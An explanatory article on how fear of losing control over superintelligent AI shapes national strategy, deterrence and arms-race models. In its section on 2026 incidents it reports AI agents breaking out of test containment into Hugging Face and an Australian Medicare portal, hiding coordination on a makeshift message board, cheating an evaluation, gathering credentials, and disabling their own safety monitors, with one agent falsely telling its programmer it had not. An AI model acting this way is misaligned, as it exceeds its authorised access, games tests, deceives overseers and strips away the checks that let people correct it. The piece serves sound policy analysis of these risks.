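# Loss of control over superintelligent AI as a motive for national strategy and for deterring dangerous AI projects

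## What is loss of control, and why would a state fear it?

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down an important AI system. The worry is nearly as old as the field. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon surpass its makers. Treating loss of control as a national security problem is newer. Some strategists now argue that an AI system that escaped human control would endanger every country, including those that did not help build it, and that governments therefore have reason to restrain their own AI projects and to stop dangerous ones elsewhere. The main text is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who at the time ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*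 treats loss of control as a threat alongside two more familiar ones, rival states and rogue actors. Rogue actors are the terrorist groups, criminals, individuals and small pariah states that might misuse or release dangerous AI.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Any AI system needs compute, the computing power used to train and run it, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished AI. Compute takes up a lot of space and electricity, so a government may be able to find it. Weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has a copy can run and alter it even if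 the original is deleted.

Writers disagree about how severe an event must be to count as "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in a *Q&A* (2026), describes models that stray from their authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the unwanted results. That description could cover a single program that runs out of control at one company for an afternoon. At the top level of the severity scale in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work and the harm reaches economies and national security. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade cases by severity and persistence. Persistence is probably the more useful measure for a strategist, since a state can recover from a brief crisis.

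### Three routes

Hendrycks and colleagues think people could lose control of AI through gradual dependence, through one person's deliberate act, or by accident during automated research.

Dependence on AI starts with ordinary commerce. Firms that let AI make decisions outpace firms that insist on human judgement, so the cautious firms must do the same or fail. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, people need still more AI to keep up. The systems move from drafting emails to running departments and supply chains, and the people who used to do that work lose the skill. Armed forces face the same pressure, because an army without the technology would expect to lose to one that had it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the end state to a power grid, which a society cannot switch off without immense harm. Each step saves somebody time or money, and people lose control without any machine seizing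 it. IST also expects loss of control to emerge gradually. This route is the easiest to believe because it requires neither superintelligence nor a malfunction. Because the loss has no clear date, it also gives a government very little to act on.

A single person could deliberately cause loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent (a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction) that lacks safeguards. Someone has already tried this with ChaosGPT, a crude agent instructed to cause harm, which achieved nothing. A much more capable agent told to "survive and spread" might copy itself across scattered data centres, steal money to pay for more computing and blackmail people who got in its way. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, so parts of this method have already worked. In their worst case,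 the agent uses hijacked robots to attack humanity with biological weapons. The early steps require much less than this last one, which depends on robots they concede are still rudimentary. The scenario also leaves out anyone using equally capable AI to hunt the agent down.

An intelligence recursion is AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation without human direction. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies of it, working around the clock, would have the output of about a million people. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year.

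Speed threatens control because safeguards take time to build and test. Steering a recursion depends on controlling its first step, and safeguards for today's systems are only partly reliable. Engineers usually learn by trying things and fixing what breaks, but nobody can rehearse the later stages of a recursion at scale without risking the disaster itself, and a failure may leave no way back to a safer configuration. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if people start a full-throttle recursion, losing control is "highly likely and the default". Their premises support only the weaker claim that nobody could be confident of keeping control. That may still be enough for a government to decide not to tolerate such a project in a rival country.

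### Would a recursion run that fast?

Much depends on the tenfold figure, which Hendrycks and colleagues assume rather than derive. The assumption is moderate. Suppose that 10,000 people now do the relevant research. Adding the equivalent of a million researchers would multiply the labour about a hundredfold, so a tenfold speed-up implies that progress grows only with the square root of labour. That leaves plenty of room for duplicated work and waits for computing time.

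Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how much each improvement hastens the next. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes twelve months. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain) take just under two years. If ideas get harder to find and each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, ten doublings take almost 26 years. The mathematician I. J. Good called the accelerating case an "intelligence explosion"; others call it the singularity. Much of the disagreement about it is over which of these two series is closer to reality.

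Rendall and colleagues call the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) perhaps one of the two strongest sceptical pieces available. Diminishing returns, as in the 26-year example, are an obvious reason for doubt. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the objection that even the most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production, and then into people's working habits, before they change an economy.

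The reply is that the loop need not stop at software. AI could also improve chips and the capacity to manufacture them, and each success draws in more investment. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already in the use of AI coding agents for AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave even odds or better that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The survey measures opinion, so the case rests mainly on the argument about chips and coding agents, which shows only that the loop has begun, not that each cycle is faster than the last.

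Still, the procurement objection applies much less to research inside one company's data centres than to the spread of AI through hospitals and factories, at least until the research needs new chips. A slow recursion would also make only one route to losing control less likely, because neither creeping dependence nor a deliberate release requires an intelligence explosion.

### What AI agents did in 2026

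In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and offline, but during training in May and June, agents had already found ways onto the internet and turned a shared internal software store into a message board. One team saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not grasp what it meant. Staff rebuilt the store, which wiped the board, but the agents set up another almost at once. They pooled discoveries, divided up the work, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained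 a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July prompted staff to begin stopping the tests, and OpenAI later quarantined the model's weights.

The agents did all this to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but had read online that the grader would check their method too. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so the break-in gained them nothing. More worryingly, some agents strayed from their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group to use. One agent also wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then reminded itself of the goal.

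OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed escapes from containment that summer, according to the summary of *Sovereign Agents* on the *Featured Reports* page of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. OpenAI then began publishing its cases under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first batch in September. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had rated two of the newest cases "critical", yet had taken months to discover or disclose them.

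Monitoring had worked fairly well until the autumn of 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had collected 44 cases by mid-2026 in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In none of them had an agent effectively disabled its monitors. But on 3 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent repairing a testing system switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team, relying on an earlier instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, OpenAI found that another agent had removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguard and had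 read a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence as one possible cause but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

None of these agents was a superintelligence, and people did regain control. In July the agents interfered with one another's work and misjudged the test they were trying to beat. Nor do the cases fit the three routes neatly: nobody released the agents on purpose, no recursion had escaped its overseers, and OpenAI could switch the agents off without ruining itself. They do show that capable systems can take harmful actions nobody ordered, as a by-product of an assigned task, and can get past controls their own developer built. A sceptic can fairly answer that OpenAI had lowered the safeguards for the July tests and has tightened them since. But much of the reassurance in the July case comes from the agents' clumsiness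 and from an alarm that sounded eleven days after they had rebuilt their message board. It would be rash to count on either with a system far more capable than its overseers. Applying these cases to superintelligence is still an extrapolation, and it could prove too pessimistic, since better systems may also be better at understanding what people want from them.

### Why one country's accident concerns the others

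In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent got into a foreign government's system, a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The intrusion might also have affected three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Officials were angriest that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, which Albanese called "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

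The known damage was small, but this is the arrangement that worries strategists. An American company ran the agent and an Australian public service suffered the intrusion, while Australia's government had no say beforehand and did not know about it for months afterwards. CNAS (2018) had already grouped AI systems with pathogens, computer viruses and radiation as things that others might release by accident and that "could become as much our problem as theirs". A program that can copy itself over the internet does not weaken with distance as radiation does.

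Developers are badly placed to manage this risk by themselves. A company that pursues a dangerous project keeps the profits if it succeeds, but most of the people who would be harmed if it fails live elsewhere and have no vote in the company or its country. Courts can make a company pay for a data breach, but no damages would repair a permanent loss of control. A careful developer also has no power over a careless one abroad. Governments have spies, diplomats and armed forces, which give them at least some means of finding out about a foreign project and objecting to it.

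Rival states may object to an AI project even if they expect it to go well. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with a highly capable AI jeopardises everyone's security if it loses control of the AI, and threatens the survival of its peers if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a motive to interfere whichever outcome they think is more likely. The motive that comes from loss of control depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. Governments already handle cross-border harms like the Medicare breach with complaints, investigations and law. Sabotaging another country's data centres would be a far more serious act, and fear of an accident could justify it only if the accident might be impossible to recover from. No incident so far has been of that kind, so a government that acts on this fear is relying on a forecast.

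A government can use two kinds of threat to discourage a foreign AI project. Deterrence by denial discourages the project by making it likely to fail, as with a credible threat to wreck a training run before it finishes. Deterrence by punishment threatens a separate penalty, such as trade sanctions against the country hosting the run.

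## How do rival states, rogue actors and loss of control fit into one strategy?

Deterrence works only on someone who can receive a threat and has something to lose, such as a government with large data centres. A terrorist cell may own nothing worth bombing or sanctioning, and a program that has already copied itself across the internet has no single location to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence, to hold back rival states, with nonproliferation, to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. They add competitiveness, which means building up a country's own economy and armed forces so that it can cope with the changes AI brings. They call the package the Multipolar Strategy because it leaves advanced AI with several powers and lets none dominate.

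### Where the framework came from

Hendrycks and colleagues drew their strategy from the Cold War. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate and destroy it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the same hostile governments a common interest in keeping bomb material away from everyone else. Containment, the model for competitiveness, was the American policy of checking Soviet expansion without fighting the Soviet Union directly. This last parallel is loose, because containment limited another country's power, whereas chip factories and drone production mostly add to one's own.

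The worry about losing control comes from a different source, CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. It addressed a military that wanted technological superiority over every potential enemy. Danzig argued that armed forces would sometimes lose control of complex, opaque technologies, and that superiority would add to the danger because other countries soon copy each advance and often spend less on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues quote his line that "superiority is not synonymous with security", but Danzig also doubted their main tool, deterrence, because it "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence".

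One possible answer is that somebody must decide to start an intelligence recursion before an accident can happen during one, and a threat can influence that decision. Threats work only against projects that people recognise as dangerous beforehand. Nobody would have thought to deter the hacking evaluation from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. For accidents of that kind, Danzig recommended planning for failure and working with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and common contingency plans.

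The think tank RAND published a list of five problems in February 2025, a month before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, explained them to a US Senate subcommittee:

- **Wonder weapons:** AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot hit back.
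- **Systemic shifts:** Power might move more slowly towards the states that adopt AGI best, even if others invented it.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI might coach amateurs through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
- **Artificial entities:** An AGI might act independently and resist people who tried to turn it off.
- **Instability:** The pursuit of AGI might lead states into arms races or pre-emptive attacks, even if they were wrong about what AGI could do.

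### Six threats and three tools

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their three dangers into six threats and match each with a response.

| Danger | Threat | Tool | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | A state uses AI to develop a superweapon | Deterrence | Threaten to sabotage the project |
| Rival states | Economic power shifts to whoever has the most AI chips | Competitiveness | Make advanced chips at home |
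| Rogue actors | Terrorists use AI for biological or cyber attacks | Nonproliferation | Keep chips, weights and dangerous abilities out of their reach |
| Loss of control | Somebody releases an agent without safeguards | Nonproliferation | Keep such agents away from people who might release them |
| Loss of control | A recursion outruns its safeguards | Deterrence | Threaten to sabotage the project |
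| Loss of control | People gradually come to depend on AI | Competitiveness | Give AI systems a duty of loyalty, and use AI forecasts to show people where their decisions lead |

The "superweapon" might be a way of finding every nuclear submarine, or a missile defence that could stop any retaliatory strike. Either could give one state a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others. Hendrycks and colleagues rank a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure below these, because the victim would still have its nuclear deterrent.

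Loss of control takes up half the table, and the strategy addresses each of its three forms with a different tool. The split makes sense because each form has a different source. A full-speed recursion needs a huge and fairly conspicuous project, so there is somebody to deter. A single reckless person can release an agent, so the best defence is to keep such people from getting one. Dependence grows inside a country's own economy, where foreign threats and chip controls do little. But the strategy has no tool for loss of control as such, and the table doesn't cover an AI that has already escaped.

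The answer to gradual dependence is the weakest of the six. Under the heading of competitiveness, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems owe their users the kind of duties a professional adviser owes a client, including loyalty and openness. These duties might keep an individual system honest, but they would not remove the competitive pressure to hand over more decisions.

### The strategies they reject

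Supporters of a hands-off strategy oppose compulsory safety tests and export controls on chips, and want developers to keep releasing model weights openly. They argue that restrictions would help China win, and that AI favours defenders, so a terrorist or rival who obtained it would gain little. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage where attacks could do the most harm. An engineered pathogen could spread long before anyone developed a cure, and power and water systems often run software that nobody has patched for years. They accept that defenders do better with frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. They therefore base their case against open release on the most dangerous abilities, and on the fact that nobody can recall weights once they are public.

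A voluntary moratorium would halt development immediately, or as soon as tests revealed a hazardous ability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want those abilities. Without verification (checking that the other side is keeping to the limit), each government would suspect its rival of continuing in secret and would continue too. Their own strategy has a similar weakness, since a state must know something about a foreign project before it can threaten it. But a saboteur can act on suspicion, whereas a government that stops its own work wants good evidence that others have stopped. Sabotage is therefore easier to organise than a treaty, but more prone to error.

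The monopoly strategy would put one project in charge of advanced AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine this project as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites would spot it easily and missiles could reach it. China would have strong reason to attack before the project finished, whether it feared that the United States would use the AI to dominate it or would lose control of the AI.

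Hendrycks and colleagues give much less attention to a shared version of this idea, an international consortium like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They say mainly that it has attracted less interest from policymakers. But they hope the standoff they propose will end in something similar, with several governments supervising a slow recursion and negotiating how to share the benefits. They seem to disagree with the consortium's supporters mostly about timing, since they expect rivals to block one another first and cooperate later, after economic growth has eased relations. A supporter could reasonably ask why years of mutual threats would make cooperation easier.

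### Four meanings of "rogue"

Writers on this subject use the word "rogue" for four things. A rogue state is a government that flouts international rules, such as North Korea's. "Rogue actor" is a broader term that also includes people outside government. A rogue AI is a system acting outside its operators' control, even if those operators are reputable. A rogue data centre is a site where people train or run AI in breach of an agreed limit, even if the AI follows their instructions.

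"Rogue" means different things in "rogue AI" and "rogue actors", and the two are easy to confuse. News reports described OpenAI's 2026 incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, as cases of "rogue AI". That break-in does not show that governments must keep advanced chips away from rogue actors, because the company running the agents was American, well known and entitled to its chips. Stricter export controls would not have prevented the break-in, though better containment at OpenAI might have. The case for chip controls needs separate evidence about what terrorists or pariah states could do with AI that obeys them.

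### Other ways to divide the danger

Rendall and colleagues also describe a "triple risk", but all three of their dangers come from the race to build AGI first. A country that races might still be overtaken by its rival, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of what they build. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, while losing control to something more intelligent than people is new. They don't list rogue actors as a separate danger.

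The difficulty of measuring AI capability adds to the danger of war. Governments can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that estimates of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. Two states might go to war because each thought it would win, and one might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. An automated military could also leave leaders less time to discover such a mistake.

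This way of dividing the danger affects how sabotage is judged. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the threat of sabotage as a tool and escalation as a side effect to manage. Rendall and colleagues count war as one of the three main harms, much as RAND counts instability as one of its five problems. On that view, a threat that made a runaway AI less likely but war more likely would be justified only if the first effect outweighed the second. Rendall and colleagues would prefer that the United States work on AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race.

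CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists large-scale loss of control among five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The others are economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political after-effects. This implies that an accident could hurt one country and help its rival, which seems to conflict with the claim that loss of control threatens every state alike. Both can be true, depending on the size of the accident. A failure that wrecked only the American economy might leave China relatively stronger, but neither country would gain from an AI that nobody could contain.

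Smaller accidents may be far more common. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life, each well short of a national catastrophe but together causing large losses. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. A country that handles such accidents well could overtake one that reached advanced AI first. For example, if the leader gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 45 to accidents, it nets 55, while a follower that gains 80 and loses 15 nets 65.

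If Jackson is right, managing AI risk is a way of competing, and a government has a selfish reason to do it even if its rivals do not. Hendrycks and colleagues mention resilience mainly as something that nonproliferation gives governments time to build. Resilience deserves a bigger place in their strategy because it is useful after an accident, when deterrence has already failed. It would not help against an AI that prevented people from recovering at all.

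### Do the categories hold up?

Deterrence is poorly suited to an escaped AI. Mitre suggests that a sufficiently autonomous AGI might count as an independent actor in world affairs. Such an actor would have no territory or population to threaten, and threatening to destroy the AI itself would probably achieve nothing. A threat changes behaviour only if the target can avoid the penalty by complying, and no government could safely promise to leave such a system alone. Deterrence therefore has to target the people who might build the system or start recursive self-improvement, before they do so.

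The three dangers also cause one another. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) connected them before *Superintelligence Strategy* did, warning that military competition could lead to a loss of human control and that states which believed they were in an arms race might cut corners on testing. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI may make cyberattacks harder to trace, so an attack by a small group could set two great powers against each other.

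Remedies can also conflict. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of Mitre's views, progress on one of RAND's problems could make another worse. Protecting model weights is one example. A government could try to secure them even against a superpower's spies, which would also keep them from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against this because the secrecy would drive away foreign researchers and increase the risk of a clash with rivals. They propose security that can stop a well-funded terrorist group but perhaps not a superpower. A rival may then steal the weights, creating another copy that somebody could leak or mishandle.

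The categories are still useful for deciding which officials should handle each danger, but they are less useful for judging a policy, because a measure that reduces one danger may increase another.

### What about the AI that armies already use?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced it with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The military came close to boarding the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts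 warn of AI warfare risk*, quotes one source as saying the episode "almost started a war".

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that talk of superintelligence hides dangers like the one this incident revealed. He complains that politicians and journalists keep asking whether rogue AI will end humanity, but few put the question to the Department of Defense. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) makes a broader criticism that includes the harm done by data centres. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender also argue that unreliable AI in high-stakes settings is the more immediate danger.

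The critics have found a real gap, because in this case no state had a superweapon, no terrorist was involved and no AI had escaped. The closest match in the framework is gradual dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that human oversight of military AI could shrink to repeatedly clicking "accept", and that a small AI error could set off a "flash war" before anyone intervened. They propose requiring explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. But in this case a human analyst was using the model, and the people preparing to intercept the ship believed a false report. Approval offers little protection when the person approving has no independent way to check the facts. Danzig warned in 2018 that keeping "humans in the loop" would be of little and declining benefit.

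The complaint about distraction is harder to support. People can worry about both problems, and some measures, such as testing AI before relying on it, would help with both. Biddle also suggests that the ship incident could have led to human extinction, but that would require a long chain of events between boarding a ship and a nuclear war, so his scenario is at least as speculative as the ones he criticises for being vague.

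His objection more seriously weakens the competitiveness part of the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues want armed forces to carefully bring AI into command and control so that they do not fall behind their rivals. The ship incident suggests that staying careful will be hard during a war, when officers have the least time to check the AI's output.

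## Does the fear of losing control make states race or hold back?

A government that fears losing control of AI could hold back its own developers and try to persuade its rivals to do the same. Or it could decide that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so the most careful country should do it first. Both sides usually accept that the danger is real, but they disagree about how rivals would react and how much worse a loss of control would be than defeat.

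### The case for racing

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He also thought that winning would make AI safer. He proposed that the United States "cash in" part of a healthy lead, for instance by doing extra work on alignment (getting AI to act as its designers and users intend) during an intelligence explosion (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A country with a two-year lead can stop for a year and still finish first, but a two-week lead leaves almost no time to stop. Aschenbrenner hoped that Washington would then use its position to set up an international safety regime.

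In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave racing official support by proposing an AGI Manhattan Project. This was the commission's top recommendation that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Hendrycks and colleagues put the original Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. A month after the recommendation, Katzke and Futerman judged that it had not yet much affected American policy, which aimed at a general technological lead over China. A country can seek that lead without racing to superintelligence, and critics of racing mostly do not criticize that aim.

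The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing toward clarity", an essay in a volume RAND published in 2025, that faster AGI development could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who think AGI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead governments to misjudge one another. If so, the risk of war may be higher in the uncertain years before AGI arrives than afterwards, and there is some value in getting through those years quickly.

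*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but carefully sets out the argument for it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would bring a strategic monopoly, that a country's security depends on who gets that monopoly, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and speed up growth, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too, which is a problem for anyone who wants a pause in order to do that research.

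Even a government that takes loss of control seriously might decide to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it abstains. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. That decision depends heavily on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. If a Chinese project also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, abstaining would mean an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance and a 2 per cent chance of loss of control, while building would mean a 10 per cent chance of loss of control. Building would then be the better choice only if loss of control were less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

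### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises behind a race to superintelligence and argue that they make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence could overpower every army, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the country that built it. They think the same premise makes a loss of control more likely. A slowly growing lead would give rivals time to copy the technology, steal it or attack, so only a sudden leap in capability could produce a strategic monopoly. Such a leap would also leave the least time to check that safeguards still work. It is hard to dispute how severe a loss of control would be, but the argument that it becomes more likely is less certain. A developer might prepare well for a leap, although a race pulls money and people away from that preparation.

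Their most damaging point is that the lead Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work might provoke a rival to attack the project, if the rival saw itself falling hopelessly behind. The rival would hold off if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and nobody would need to race against it. It might also hold off if the leader deceived it, but that would mean hiding enormous data centres and their electricity use. Or it might hold off because it still expected to win, but then it must be close behind, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

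Theft makes a large lead even harder to keep. Soviet spies got key information out of the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman note that stopping espionage completely would leave attack as a rival's main way to avoid defeat. They add that a superintelligence under firm control would give the few people controlling it the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over rival countries, so a country that raced to protect democracy could lose it at home.

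Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning an AI race would give a country a strategic monopoly. A monopoly may require a wide lead, for example being at capability level 30 while rivals are at 15, and a one-level lead may bring very little. An intelligence explosion could create a lead that wide, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the winning AI, in which case no country would have the monopoly.

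They also answer the claim that safety research needs advanced AI. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities lose much of their value if nobody can stop development when the results are bad, and legislatures and diplomats would not work any faster. The argument about halved time is weaker if AI systems come to do most of the safety research, because that research would speed up too. But developers would still have to assign AI systems to safety research, and a race gives them good reason to use those systems for other work.

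It is also disputed whether any country is racing yet. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel forced to if Americans keep talking as though it were. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary example from the American Enterprise Institute. Shortly after prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. Such a plan might make a government hesitate to stop first, although one company's plan is not a national race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is ever certain to race whatever happens, and they do not say what a country should do if one were.

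### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side does best by holding back if its rival holds back and racing if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone.

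Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' view and change its payoffs step by step until the game becomes a trust dilemma. At first each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. The danger of catastrophe reduces the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Doubts about the strategic monopoly reduce the lone racer's 4 to 3, and the benefits of cooperation raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

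Setting the payoff of a mutual race at 1 to represent catastrophe does not give states a reason to hold back. A lone racer still gets 4 and a state that holds back alone still gets 0, so racing remains the better choice whatever the other state does. Fear of a catastrophic race changes this only if it also makes racing alone less attractive. It probably should, because a lone racer can lose control too.

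Katzke and Futerman use more optimistic payoffs: 10 each if both states hold back, 2 for a lone racer, 0 for its rival, and 1 each if both race. Under these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, the chance must exceed one in three. Both sets of payoffs are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on how theirs are ranked. The tables therefore show that a trust dilemma is possible, but not that the United States and China are in one.

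### The first race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives its results from a model of a simple contest. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 minus "enmity", which runs from 0 for teams that do not mind who wins to 1 for teams that think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

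A team that cuts safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning but accepts a slightly higher risk of disaster if it wins. In equilibrium the two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the safety level is µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With µ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 per cent do. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely, so within the model there is a strong argument for diplomacy.

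In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when two hostile teams can see each other's capability, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This weakens the case that openness between rivals will calm a race. But the result concerns only knowledge of how capable a rival is. The model includes no agreement to stop, so it doesn't show what would happen if inspectors could confirm that a rival had stopped.

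The model also leaves out the fear of losing control. In it, a disaster can never be worse than a hated rival's victory, so the model cannot represent a government that would rather lose than risk extinction.

### Letting catastrophe be worse than defeat

Roussel and colleagues removed that limit in May 2026. Their model has two states and four main variables:

- **Capability gap:** how far the leading state is ahead, taking in computing power, research progress and GDP.
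- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (C):** how bad a loss of control is for both states, on the same scale. It can be greater than 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** how far luck, as opposed to capability, decides the winner.

Each state either races or pauses. A winner that paused has no risk of losing control, while a winner that raced has a 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of researchers, but it is a judgement within a wide range of opinion. In the large 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues also use, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while median estimates for extinction itself are often around 5 per cent.

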